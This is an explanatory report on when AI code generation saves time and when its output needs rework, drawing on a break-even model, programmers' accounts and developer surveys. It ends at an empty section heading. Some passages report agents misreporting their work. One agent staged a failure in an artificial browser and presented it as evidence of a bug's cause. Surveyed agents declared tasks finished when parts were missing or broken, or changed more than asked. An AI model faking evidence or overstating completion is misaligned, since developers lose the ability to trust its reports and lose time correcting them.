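# When AI code generation saves programmers time and when its output has to be reworked

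## How coding assistants are used and what decides whether they save time

A coding assistant is a tool that uses a large language model (LLM) to write or change program code. An LLM is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, including source code. The first assistant to reach a mass audience, GitHub Copilot, went on general release in June 2022. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where a large share of the world's programmers keep their projects. Programmers commonly report that these tools save them time on routine work but also produce code that somebody then has to fix. Whether the time saved on a given task exceeds the time spent fixing the code depends on a few quantities that are easy to define but hard to measure.

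### Completion, chat and agents

People work with coding assistants in three ways, best distinguished by who executes the work. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) make this the main distinction, rather than model quality. They separate tools that propose text, which a person must read, adapt, place and run, from tools that operate the computer.

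Line completion is the oldest way of using a coding assistant. As the programmer types, the tool suggests the rest of the line or a whole function, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or keeps typing. Deep TabNine offered this in 2019, and Copilot followed with a preview in June 2021. The programmer still decides what to write and in which file, types the beginning, judges each suggestion in a second or two, runs the program and finds the bugs.

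Chat arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022. Programmers describe what they want in ordinary sentences and get back an explanation or a block of code, often a full function. Requests can be much larger than with completion, but they also take more work, because the programmer has to give the tool the relevant parts of the project, read the answer, change its names to fit, paste it into the right place and run it. Quispe and Xu note that, as of mid-2023, none of the common tools could open a second file, run a test or read an error message unprompted. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) groups completion and chat together as "copilots", tools that help while the developer stays in charge.

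A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands by itself. According to *Echoes of AI* (2025), it takes a high-level task, makes a plan, carries it out, checks the result and revises until it meets a stopping condition. The first widely used examples, Devin and SWE-agent, came out in March 2024. The mass-market ones followed between November 2024 and June 2025, starting with agent modes in the editors Cursor and Windsurf, then in Copilot, then Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The programmer still has to specify the result precisely enough, break up tasks that are too large, and check what comes back. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes this as a change from driver to reviewer.

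Some modes fall between completion and agents. According to Microsoft's *Review GitHub Copilot features*, in Copilot's edit mode the person chooses which files the tool may change and accepts or rejects the edits after every turn, while in agent mode the tool picks the files, proposes terminal commands and keeps going until the task is complete. Most of the big products now offer several of these modes, so you can tell little from a product's name about how somebody used it. For example, a 2022 study of Copilot is about completion, but one from 2026 may well be about agents.

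### Boilerplate, repetition and complexity

Boilerplate is code that follows a known pattern and requires few decisions. A class that holds a customer's name, email address and postcode and does nothing else is boilerplate, and so is most of the code that displays a web form, checks that the user has filled in every field and saves the answers. Trivial code, by contrast, is a change so small that typing it takes about as long as asking an assistant for it, such as raising a timeout from 30 seconds to 60.

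Rework is the time people spend correcting, rewriting or discarding generated code. It happens in rounds of correction. In one round, a programmer might notice that an invoice total omits sales tax, add the tax or tell the assistant to add it, and check the new version. The first reading of a draft counts as review rather than rework because a careful programmer would do it even if the draft were perfect.

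Changes normally reach a shared project through a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others review before somebody merges it. The author makes the changes on a branch, a separate line of the project's history, and asks to merge them into the main one. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that this process lets colleagues catch bugs before they reach the main branch, comment on specific lines and keep a record of what changed and why. For example, a colleague reviewing a small pull request, perhaps a dozen lines in two files, might ask for a missing test and approve the changes once the author adds it.

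Reviewers often complain about repetition, citing DRY ("don't repeat yourself"), the convention that each piece of logic should exist in only one place. Here is a violation in Python.

```python
def invoice_total(items):
    subtotal = sum(i.price * i.quantity for i in items)
    return subtotal * 1.20      # 20% sales tax

def refund_total(items):
    amount = 0
    for item in items:
        amount += item.price * item.quantity
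    return amount * 1.20
```

Both functions multiply prices by quantities, add up the results and apply a 20% tax. Both are correct today. If the rate rises to 21% and a programmer updates `invoice_total` but overlooks `refund_total`, the shop will refund customers less than they paid. Writing the calculation once and having both functions call it prevents this. Programmers call this kind of change refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does.

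Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas, who coined the phrase and whose book *The Pragmatic Programmer* made DRY famous, meant more by it than a ban on copied code. In *Orthogonality and the DRY Principle*, an interview with both of them (Venners, 2003), Thomas complained that most people read it that way. The rule is that every piece of knowledge in a system, including database layouts, test plans and documentation, should have one authoritative representation. Otherwise the versions drift apart, or somebody has to maintain them in parallel. Thomas gave the example of a client with an online membership system who asked for commas in all the numbers, which took one change because one piece of code formatted every number. On this reading, boilerplate need not violate DRY. Twenty forms can share a layout without harm, but it is a problem if each contains its own rule for what counts as a valid postcode.

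Researchers can count copied code much more easily than copied knowledge, so they look for code clones, pieces of code that repeat one another. They sort them into four types, which *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) defines by how far the two pieces differ. Suppose someone copies `invoice_total`:

- A Type-1 clone differs only in comments, spacing and layout.
- A Type-2 clone may also have new names or values, for instance `amount` for `subtotal`.
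- A Type-3 clone also has statements added, removed or changed, such as an extra line that rounds to the nearest cent.
- A Type-4 clone does the same job with differently built code, which is how `refund_total` relates to `invoice_total`.

Copying and pasting mostly produces the first three types, which software can find by comparing text or structure. Type 4 is harder to detect, and it is also what one would expect from an assistant that has never read the file containing `invoice_total`. Any clone makes more work for whoever maintains the code because, as Roy and Cordy (2007) point out in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, a bug in one copy means that somebody should check all the others. Fifteen years before Copilot went on sale, they estimated that duplicated code makes up about 5% to 20% of a software system, so repetition in generated code has to be compared with repetition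 in code that people write.

Another complaint is that generated code is needlessly complicated. The usual measure of this is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. McCabe (1976) defined it in *A Complexity Measure* by drawing the program as a graph, with blocks of code as nodes and possible jumps between them as edges. The complexity of a single function is the number of edges minus the number of nodes, plus 2. A plain if-then-else has four edges and four nodes, so its complexity is 2. McCabe also proved that the complexity equals the number of conditions plus one. For example, a function that waives the delivery charge when the order exceeds $50 and the buyer is a member has two conditions, so its complexity is 3.

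McCabe's measure counts independent paths because the total number of paths can grow exponentially. His example is a 50-line program of 25 consecutive if-statements, which has about 33.5 million possible paths but a complexity of 26. McCabe suggested 10 as a "reasonable, but not magical" upper limit, with an exception for long lists of simple alternatives. The measure depends only on decisions, so adding ordinary statements or giving every variable a useless name does not change it. Copying a function that scores 3 adds another function that scores 3. Code can therefore score well on complexity and still be tedious to read.

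### The break-even sum

Suppose a task takes a programmer T minutes by hand. With an assistant, the same programmer spends p minutes asking for the code, r minutes reviewing the first draft and then n correction rounds of c minutes each. The assistant saves time when

p + r + n × c < T

or, put in terms of the corrections, when n is below (T − p − r) / c.

All of these are minutes of the programmer's time. An agent's forty-minute run doesn't count if the programmer answers email or reviews something else in the meantime, but time spent watching it belongs in p or c. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) sets out a similar sum for AI-assisted work in general, with a separate term for waiting.

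Completion, chat and agents take up a programmer's time in different ways. With completion, writing the request takes almost no time, because the half-typed line is the request, and checking the suggestion takes a glance. With chat, the programmer also has to collect the right context for the question. With an agent, the programmer may write a page of careful instructions and then review a pull request that touches fifteen files. The programmer's experience matters too, and Quispe and Xu assume in their model that checking is easier for stronger developers and in more familiar languages.

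The three tasks below are invented examples, with round numbers to keep the sums easy. Later sections give measured values. The legacy codebase in the table is a large, long-lived body of code with its own conventions.

| Invented task | T (by hand) | p (ask) | r (review) | c (per round) | Break-even rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard form | 30 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| A change in a legacy codebase | 60 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
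| Renaming one variable | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Boilerplate is the standard example. The request is short because the pattern is well known, and the review is short because the programmer knows what the result should look like. Asking and reviewing take 6 of the 30 minutes the programmer would need to write the code by hand. The programmer therefore breaks even after four 6-minute rounds of rework and saves 6 minutes if only three are needed.

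The legacy change takes twice as long by hand but leaves time for only half as many rounds of correction. Of the 60 minutes it would take by hand, the programmer spends 10 explaining unwritten conventions to the assistant and 20 checking that the new code follows them and doesn't duplicate existing code. The remaining 30 minutes are enough for two rounds of correction, and each extra 15 minutes of reading would remove one of them.

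Using the assistant to rename the variable can never save time. Even if it gets the change right at once, asking takes a minute and checking takes another, which adds up to the two minutes it takes by hand. Longer tasks can have the same problem if they are awkward to describe. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), some of the developers who saw no gain said that writing a sufficiently detailed prompt was no easier than writing the code.

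A programmer does not know n in advance. A simple way to predict it is to suppose that each attempt, the first draft included, succeeds with the same probability q, independently of the attempts before it. Call the expected number of corrections E. With probability q there are none. With probability 1 − q there is one, after which the programmer is back in the same position and can expect E more. So E = (1 − q)(1 + E), and solving for E gives

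E = (1 − q) / q.

An assistant that succeeds half the time needs one correction on average, and one that succeeds a fifth of the time needs four. The standard form therefore breaks even at a success rate of q = 1/5 and the legacy change at q = 1/3. The rename breaks even only if the assistant always succeeds (q = 1).

Programmers can lose time even though these thresholds are low, partly because q varies from task to task. Suppose half of a programmer's forms are ordinary ones with q = 0.9, and the other half have some odd requirement that lowers q to 0.1. The average q is 0.5, which suggests one correction per form. The real average is about 4.6, because the hard forms need nine each on average, and the programmer loses time overall. Attempts are probably not independent either. An assistant that has misread a request once is quite likely to misread it again, so later attempts are less likely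 to succeed than the first.

The remedy is to stop when carrying on, which takes c / q minutes on average, would take longer than writing the code by hand in T. Time already spent on failed attempts doesn't matter, because it is gone either way. For the standard form, carrying on makes sense while q is above 1/5. For the legacy change, carrying on makes sense while q is above 1/4, but starting makes sense only if q is above 1/3. Between those values, the programmer should not have asked but, having asked and failed once, should ask again. The programmer has to know q to apply this rule, which is difficult, but in practice two or three failures in a row are decent evidence that q is low.

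*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a stricter habit, in which a worker who detects an error redoes the task without the AI. An assistant then saves time only if q exceeds (p + r) / T. The break-even point for the standard form is still 1/5, but for the legacy change it rises to 1/2, because redoing a failed attempt takes a full hour, while correcting it would have taken 15 minutes.

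Better models raise q, but even at q = 1 the programmer still spends p + r, so the speed-up can never exceed T / (p + r), which is five times for the standard form and two times for the legacy change. Lijo makes the same point about AI-assisted work generally, as a case of Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job a tool cannot speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. On the legacy change, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected time from 45 minutes to about 32, and raising it to 1 would save less than two minutes more. Beyond that, the programmer can save time only by asking or reviewing faster.

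### Costs and benefits outside the sum

Skipping review is the quickest way to reduce r. A programmer who accepts the standard form unread spends 2 minutes, finds no faults, makes no corrections and appears to have saved 28 minutes. Lijo calls this moved time, because somebody else may later spend even longer fixing the code, and proposes weighing the minutes saved against the minutes that defects take later. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. A wrong colour on an internal page is easily under that limit, but a wrong tax rate probably isn't.

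The sum leaves out later maintenance, even when the programmer reviewed the code properly. The two tax functions above both work, and a programmer in a hurry could reasonably accept the duplicate, but both will need updating when the tax rate changes. *ACEM* (2026), which proposes a cost model for software built with agents, criticises earlier productivity studies for omitting maintenance, as well as the effort of prompting and evaluating suggestions. Churn, the share of new code that somebody changes or deletes soon after it is written, is a partial measure of this later work, but it misses code that is reworked long afterwards.

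The sum also leaves out other people's time, since r includes only the time of the programmer who asked for the code. A colleague then has to read the whole pull request without having seen the conversation that produced it. If the assistant makes it easy to write longer or more frequent pull requests, the team can spend more time in total even though the author spends less.

Programmers also use assistants for work that nobody would have done by hand. A programmer who knows only Python may now ship a small tool in Rust, or write a script that would save five minutes a week but never seemed worth an afternoon. Quispe and Xu build their model around such projects, which are not worth doing alone or with a chat tool but become worthwhile once an agent can do part of the work. For these projects it makes little sense to subtract from T, because the programmer was never going to spend those T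 minutes. The comparison is instead between the value of the result and the p + r + n × c minutes it took. A programmer who cannot read Rust will have trouble estimating r, let alone doing the review. In Quispe and Xu's model, the agent's contribution is worth nothing to a developer who cannot specify and verify the work.

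## First-hand accounts by working programmers

Programmers rarely time themselves, so few could fill in the sum above for their own work. But many write on blogs and in forums about what they were building, where the assistant helped and what they had to redo. These accounts are the easiest way to see what happens in a correction round, and one includes nearly a year of records.

### Nine jobs on jsdom

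Domenic Denicola has maintained jsdom since 2012. It is a JavaScript project of just over a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser so that other programs can test web pages without opening one. On weekends between 15 March and 20 April 2025, he worked through 19 small jobs from its backlog, each of which he expected to take two hours or less. He was taking part in a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so chance decided which nine of the jobs he could use AI for. He mostly used the agent mode of the editor Cursor with Claude Sonnet 3.7 or an early Gemini 2.5 Pro, models more than a year and a half older than those on sale in December 2026.

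Denicola had an agent write short tests for dozens of known bugs, which should have suited it well because the neighbouring folders were full of examples. The agent left out the link to the bug report that belongs at the top of a jsdom test, repeated the test's name in two places, added unnecessary comments, and tested situations it had invented instead of the reported bug. Denicola refined his prompt until he got three or four tests in a row that needed no changes. Then the output would go wrong again, and he had to restart the session and paste the prompt back in. He estimated that one of the test-writing jobs would take an hour, and it took 4 hours 20 minutes.

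He was also surprised at how badly the models turned web specifications into code, because a specification is already close to a program. He thinks the models relied on older versions of the specifications that they had seen in training. When he was adding support for a newer kind of CSS rule, Gemini kept inserting a constant, 16, that the specification does not contain. Older rules have constants like that and newer ones don't, so the model was following a pattern that no longer applied.

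Denicola felt faster with AI while he was working, but after rereading his notes and seeing how much time he had lost to missteps, he concluded that it had slowed him down. He avoids drawing this conclusion from single jobs. A performance investigation with AI took him over four hours instead of the half hour he expected, but it might have taken longer without AI. Some of his estimates for the jobs he did without AI were also too high, and others too low. He had little experience with agents but doubts that this mattered much, because he found agent mode easy to learn. If he did the nine jobs again, he would write detailed descriptions and run all nine at once, so that he could review one agent's work while another was stuck in a loop.

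### SocialMize and its prompt history

For his master's thesis at the University of Turku, *AI-Assisted and Low-Code Development in Practice*, Uddin (2026) studied SocialMize, a web application he had built for planning and writing social media posts. He built it between May 2025 and April 2026 with Lovable, a website that shows a chat panel beside a live preview of the application. The developer types a request, an agent edits the files and saves the change, and the preview updates within seconds. The agent made 99.4% of the 3,945 saved changes, and the application came to about 150,000 lines of code with no automated tests.

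The standard layout components were right the first time and needed no later changes. Ordinary forms and sortable tables also tended to work on the first attempt. Changes that depended on the database took two to five follow-up prompts, and the agent sometimes referred to columns and tables that did not exist. The most heavily reworked file was the content strategy page, which has 1,232 lines but went through 29,061 lines of additions and deletions. Uddin describes this as about 24 rewrites, but replacing a line counts as both an addition and a deletion, so eleven or twelve complete replacements would produce the same total.

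Copied code makes up 3.9% of the project, below the 5% to 20% that Roy and Cordy estimated for software in general. The share is 6.6% in the 144 functions that run on the server. Lovable generated each of these separately, and many have their own copy of the same login check or of the code that verifies that a payment message is genuine. The true amount of repeated logic is probably higher, because the detection tool matches text and would miss code that does the same thing but is written differently (Type-4 clones). Uddin also complains that names such as "Component1" and "Handler" made the code tiring to read even when it worked.

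Uddin corrected the agent's code by typing further prompts, so the share he edited by hand soon after it appeared, only 0.05%, understates the rework. In a sample of 117 exchanges from the chat history, 31 were mainly about fixing defects and 29 about building features. He marked 32 of the 117 as failures by the AI, and 21 of these fell within six hours of a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. The project had 80 reverts, about 2% of all changes, compared with the 0.3% to 0.6% that Uddin has seen informally in company projects. Lovable's bot carried out 78 of them, which Uddin takes to mean that the AI corrected itself. But the bot was following his instructions, so he still had to notice the faults and spend time on them.

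Uddin also counted 29 cases in which a failure or rework followed a request for a feature or a fix within three turns. He concludes that about one feature attempt in four needed correcting, but he divided by all 117 exchanges, including planning questions and design. Only 60 exchanges were mainly attempts at a feature or a fix, so if each case began with a different attempt, the share was closer to half. Both shares are rough, because Uddin classified the exchanges himself and the second rater, another AI model, agreed with him only moderately.

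He then built three small features twice, once by hand and once with Lovable.

| Feature | By hand | With Lovable | Built first | Prompts | Prompts right first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags and filtering | 90 min | 35 min | By hand | 5 | 1 |
| Clickable search links | 50 min | 20 min | With Lovable | 3 | 2 |
| Drag-and-drop ordering | 60 min | 30 min | By hand | 4 | 1 |

Lovable cut the total from 200 minutes to 85. Uddin treats this saving as an upper limit, because he already knew the solution when he built a feature the second time. For the search links, though, he wrote the second version by hand, and Lovable was still faster. Only 4 of his 12 prompts worked the first time, so a tool with a low success rate can still save time when each round is short. In the drag-and-drop feature, the agent made a wrong assumption about the order of the list after filtering. No compiler could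 catch this mistake, and Uddin saw it only when he used the application. He admits that there may be similar faults he never noticed.

### Patterns, conventions and the long tail of corrections

Less detailed accounts report much the same split between good and bad results. In *The naked truth about AI-assisted coding*, Tsonev (2026), a web consultant who has programmed for over two decades, reports real gains as of February 2026 on boilerplate, tests, data conversion, and first drafts that an experienced developer then revises heavily. He complains about "almost right" code, which passes basic tests but mishandles errors or unusual inputs, and which he finds harder to review than obviously wrong code. His essay is a general assessment and describes no particular project.

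In *Q&A*, a post on his blog, Skycak says he enjoys using AI for tasks that need little background. For the rest, he finds it fastest to start by writing everything himself, then hand over only the tasks that have become "paint by numbers", which have a high p in the break-even sum.

An assistant that lacks this background can also miss existing code. In *After months of coding with LLMs*, Fortin (2025) describes using Cursor and Claude to rewrite an existing system with a programming language and database that were new to him. He had been working for speed and had not sat down to review the code. When he did, he found two similarly named files in the same folder that did very similar things through differently named methods.

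Better models had not solved this problem by mid-2026. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, wrote that June that models produce code that is "too defensive, too complex, too local in its reasoning". The passage appears in *Notes from the AI Coding Transition* (2026), a collection of quotations from programmers' blogs. He complains that models duplicate code and add fallbacks where they could have made the bad situation impossible. In the invoice example, every function would check for a missing price, when the program could refuse to create an item without one.

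When generated code ignores a project's conventions, the person who has to rework it is often not the one who generated it. In an *Ask HN* post from March 2026, svara (2026) asked users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, how AI-assisted coding was going for them professionally. One respondent had to merge a feature that another team had generated. It ignored the main project's design and included its own parsing code and a great deal of unnecessary error checking. Removing all this took over a week, and the respondent looked slow next to the team that had produced the feature almost instantly. The respondent's own projects, where they usually design the interfaces themselves and have Claude implement them, were moving faster.

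Another respondent, tikotus, still generates throwaway scripts and functions with clear inputs and outputs, but now mostly writes by hand any code that will need further development. Tikotus found that generating such code was slower in the long run.

In *After two years of vibecoding, I'm back to writing by hand*, Moncany reports spending three full days refactoring code that an agent had written in 20 minutes. The relevant comparison for those three days is how long the code would have taken to write by hand, not the 20 minutes. Moncany, who was building an AI video tool for estate agents, also writes that features which used to take days now take hours. The refactoring may therefore have cancelled the gain without making the feature slower than it would have been by hand.

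### Gains well beyond boilerplate

Several experienced programmers reported in 2026 that agents were writing most of their code. Wellons (2026) writes in *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career* that by March he no longer wrote any code himself at work, though he still spent much of his time reading it. Manrubia (2026) says in *Oh my craft!* that by August he had not written a line of code in months.

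Dan Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes a system he built at work that turns a customer's support request into a pull request that fixes the bug. Colleagues review every fix, and there have been no known false alarms so far. He also has agents write fuzzers, programs that run other software on large numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. He reports that in most projects this finds real and often serious bugs within minutes.

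Luu has an unusual background. He spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a processor company whose engineers relied on generated tests and did no code review by default, yet shipped fewer than one significant bug a year. He wants agents to work the same way. This replaces much of r in the sum with machine time, but somebody has to make the tests good enough. When he just tells a model to write tests, the results are poor, and even its fuzzers miss basic cases unless he directs it.

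Luu has also seen an agent's own checks go badly wrong. In 2025 he asked Codex, running GPT-5.0 or 5.1, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and produced a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that the agent had staged the failure in an artificial browser environment. Correcting an agent's work takes longer when the programmer starts from false evidence like this instead of an error message.

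A large job can go well when the project already has a reliable way to check the code. Jarred Sumner used a pre-release Claude model to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI-assisted work, writes that Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so the Claude agents could run the same tests on the new version. Sumner spent most of the 11-day job watching the agents, reading their output and changing their instructions. The software developer Paul Dix says that the result was a million lines of code, that the AI refined it over the next couple of months, and that it now runs on millions of developers' machines. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun, so Sumner had better access to the model and more reason to praise it than most programmers do.

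After AI agents translate a program into another language, someone still has to maintain the new version. In November 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, wrote about agents that had converted its 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. In the same period his own project fixed more than 200 bugs, and the Rust versions include none of those fixes.

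Knowing the subject well makes review quicker. Graham Dumpleton, who has worked on Python web servers for twenty years, published a library called wrapture in August 2026 and said an AI assistant had written every line under his direction. He knew exactly what the result had to be. Denicola knew jsdom just as well and still lost time, but he used much older models on an old codebase with strict conventions, while Dumpleton started from scratch. We cannot tell from these two accounts which difference mattered more.

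Without that knowledge, or the time to apply it, a programmer can end up with more code than they can review. In October 2026 Willison typed a single sentence on his phone asking Claude Code to build a database extension, and the agents worked for over 12 hours. He judged reviewing the result "not remotely feasible" and was not sure what to do with it.

Some programmers have gone back to writing code by hand for reasons other than time. Sethi (2026), in *I'm no longer using coding assistants on personal projects*, rates generated code at least as highly as a junior-to-intermediate developer's in most fields of programming. Ball, who helps build the coding agent Amp, writes in *joy and curiosity 76* that he still typed ten or twenty lines himself one week. He finds out what a new piece of software should do by writing it, a benefit that the break-even calculation leaves out.

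### 3,100 documents about code review

Any one of these programmers may be atypical, so it helps to read many accounts together. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) did this for code review in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, had an LLM discard those that were not about code review, kept those from 2025 and 2026, and drew a random sample of 3,100. Three LLM coders then labelled each passage, always with a verbatim quotation. One looked for ways AI weakens review, one looked for ways AI strengthens it, and the third had no such slant. The researchers themselves worked out which factors cause which, searching the labelled quotations for support and contradiction. They ended up with 26 factors and 67 causal links, and practitioners disagree about three of the links.

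Most of the links depend on how carefully reviewers read. Agents produce more code while the number of reviewers stays the same, so each reviewer skims. Generated code also looks polished, which makes reviewers less careful. Because no person wrote it, there may be nobody to ask why it is built the way it is, and reviewers have to work out the intention from the code. Teams that skim end up with code that nobody understands, which makes their next review harder. In terms of the sum, skimming lowers r now and raises c later. Reviewers who distrust generated code read more closely and catch more faults, but they take longer.

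Agarwal and colleagues turned to opinions because project records had not given them a clear answer. On GitHub, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 towards the roughly 14% typical of human-written ones by early 2026. However, whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who launched the agent counts as a reviewer, and both ways of counting are defensible.

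The researchers present the result as a theory that others should test. They treat the documents as arguments rather than as verified practice, and warn that LLMs may have written some of them and that enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell are overrepresented. The sample was drawn at random from what people publish, so at best it could show how often people write about a problem, which may be very different from how often they have it.

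### How, but not how often

First-hand accounts are good evidence of how generated code goes wrong. One well-described case is enough to establish that an agent can invent a constant, stage a bug, or write the same login check many times. The accounts also help researchers see where to look for rework. Counting hand edits in SocialMize would have missed nearly all of the rework, which is visible only in the chat history.

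First-hand accounts can't show how often AI code generation saves time or how often its output has to be reworked. Tsonev points out that people who love the tools are vocal and that people who gave up on them are quieter. The forums also have plenty of angry posts from people who had to clean up after a colleague, so the accounts may be biased in either direction. Most programmers also did the job only once, so they don't know how long it would have taken without AI, and Denicola's experience suggests that feeling faster is a poor substitute for that comparison.

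Accounts can also differ by chance. Luu gave the same small programming tasks to several models many times. On one task, the average results of the best and worst GPT set-ups differed by less than the typical variation between runs of a single set-up. Two programmers who each try a model once can therefore honestly report opposite opinions. Of all these accounts, only Uddin's comes close to giving a rate of rework, and it covers one developer using one tool on one product.

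## Surveys of what developers find faster and what they have to fix

A survey of hundreds of programmers can estimate how common an experience is, which a single account can't. But it gives the share of people who had the experience, and the break-even calculation needs the share of tasks. If 41% of developers say that their agent often makes things too complicated, we still don't know how many tasks "often" means or how long each one took to fix. The surveys also cover very different tools, from ChatGPT in the summer of 2024 to the agents of September 2026.

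### Less work and more bloated code

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The survey ran in August and September 2026 and asked about the past month or the most recent typical month, so the results describe agents only a few months older than those on sale in December 2026. Half of the respondents used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code, usually alongside other agents.

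Of the developers surveyed, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, and 72% said that tasks took less mental effort. But 41% often got code more elaborate than the task needed, and 41% often found that an agent had reported a task as finished when parts were missing or broken. And 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

These answers come largely from the same people. If 83% of a group say one thing and 65% say another, at least 48% must have said both. The break-even calculation shows one way both answers can be right. The hypothetical standard form takes 30 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to request and review, which saves 24 minutes. Even if an agent over-engineered half of such forms, and each of those took another 6 minutes to simplify, the average saving would still be 21 minutes.

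Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent. Fifty-nine percent work without one when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. A developer can therefore truthfully report a lighter workload even if the agent would have done badly on the tasks they kept.

The bloat may also take up time only later, or take up someone else's time. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved generated code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. This saves them time now, but whoever changes the file next has more code to read.

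Developers whose workload fell often still found supervision mentally demanding. Of all respondents, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, most often understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Half reported both a lighter workload and this level of strain. Roughly 60% of those whose workload had fallen reported this strain, compared with about three-quarters of everyone else.

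Asked why they had stepped in to correct an agent, 65% of developers said that it had misunderstood the job, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% had stepped in to stop a risky command. One respondent wrote of spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions", which adds to both p and c in the sum. Developers who more often got plausible but incorrect output were less likely to think that agents were worth their price, although the correlation was modest (−0.26).

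### What JetBrains engineers gain and lose

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, ran an anonymous survey of its staff in the summer of 2026. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the company, analysed the 412 responses, which came from about 16% of employees. Each respondent evaluated one or two of the AI tools they had used in the past week. The results on coding agents come from 184 people in technical jobs, who gave 197 evaluations of the company's two main agents.

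In 91% of the evaluations covering the past week's use, respondents said the agent had saved them time, with a median of 10 hours. Much of this saving probably had little to do with generating code. Respondents had used the agent for coding in 63% of evaluations and for something else, such as analysing data, research or planning, in 89%. People who used an agent only for coding reported a median saving of 3 hours, compared with 10 for those who used it for at least two other kinds of work. Across all the answers, the researchers found no clear link between using an agent for coding and the hours saved.

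The survey also invited comments on an agent's main value. Of the 74 useful answers, 31% named speed on the engineer's usual tasks, 30% named help with unfamiliar code, subjects or technologies, and another 24% described exploring ideas and attempting a wider range of tasks. The last two groups were partly describing projects they would not have taken on alone.

Sixty-seven people gave useful answers about what had cost them time:

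- 49% named wrong or low-quality output, including fixes that looked plausible but were useless.
- 24% named trouble with the tools themselves, such as outages, passwords and usage limits.
- 21% named the work of prompting and steering the agent.
- 18% named the work of verifying what it produced.

Some answers named more than one drawback. The 18% is about a dozen people, and some of the other 82% may also have found verification burdensome, since nobody asked them about it directly. One engineer wrote that at some point "time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings". But people who complained about poor output reported the same median saving as the others, 9 hours, and rated their productivity almost as high. As in the supervision survey, rework annoyed engineers but, by their own estimates, did not cancel the gain.

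Their estimates of time saved leave out the time they spent on other people's output. Of the 299 employees who answered a separate question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. Team leads had handled such material more often than others (73% against 50%). The question covered any kind of material, so some of it was probably documents and messages. Among technical staff, the median time was one hour a week for reading this material and zero for reworking it, so the main burden on colleagues was extra review.

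The researchers also compared 404 JetBrains engineers' token use over five weeks with their commits, the changes they saved to the company's code. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI providers bill. Engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice their usual number of tokens, so the researchers advise companies not to judge engineers' output by their AI spending.

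### "Almost right" code and the time to debug it

The best-known complaint about generated code, that it is "almost right", comes from the annual survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The widely quoted figures are from its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), which drew about 49,000 responses and asked people to tick every problem they had encountered with AI tools from a list. Of the 31,476 who answered that question, 66% ticked "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", 45% ticked "Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming", and 4% had encountered no problems. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) appeared in October, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries.

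Many people quote these figures the wrong way round, and the confusion may have started with Stack Overflow itself. Its blog post announcing the results, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), gives 45% for "almost right" solutions and 66% for developers who spend more time fixing them. The survey's own page gives 66% for the first and 45% for the second.

Neither figure measures how much time people lose. Someone who got one nearly correct solution all year could tick the first box. The second box does not specify whether debugging generated code takes longer than debugging one's own code or than writing the code by hand, and only the comparison with writing by hand would tell us whether the assistant was worth using. Many of the people who ticked these boxes evidently still saved time, since 70% of agent users agreed that agents had reduced their time on specific development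 tasks.

The figures are also old for this field. In mid-2025, only 31% of Stack Overflow's respondents used agents at work. Wu and colleagues cite a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did. Many of the complaints from 2025 must therefore concern line completion and chat, or agents of the generation that Denicola used on jsdom. Still, 39% of the agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed in 2026 often got plausible but incorrect output. The two surveys' questions are too different to show whether the problem has become rarer, but agent users clearly still have it.

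Google's DORA research programme looks for rework after code has reached users. According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, the survey behind its 2025 report on AI-assisted development asked respondents about the main application or service they work on. DORA relates AI use to delivery stability, which is high when few releases cause failures that the team has to fix. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, a study of small Italian firms, Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026) note that DORA's 2024 and 2025 reports both found stability falling as AI adoption rose. This is a correlation across respondents, and teams that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways. DORA's measure also does not isolate faults in generated code.

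### Which tasks developers favour

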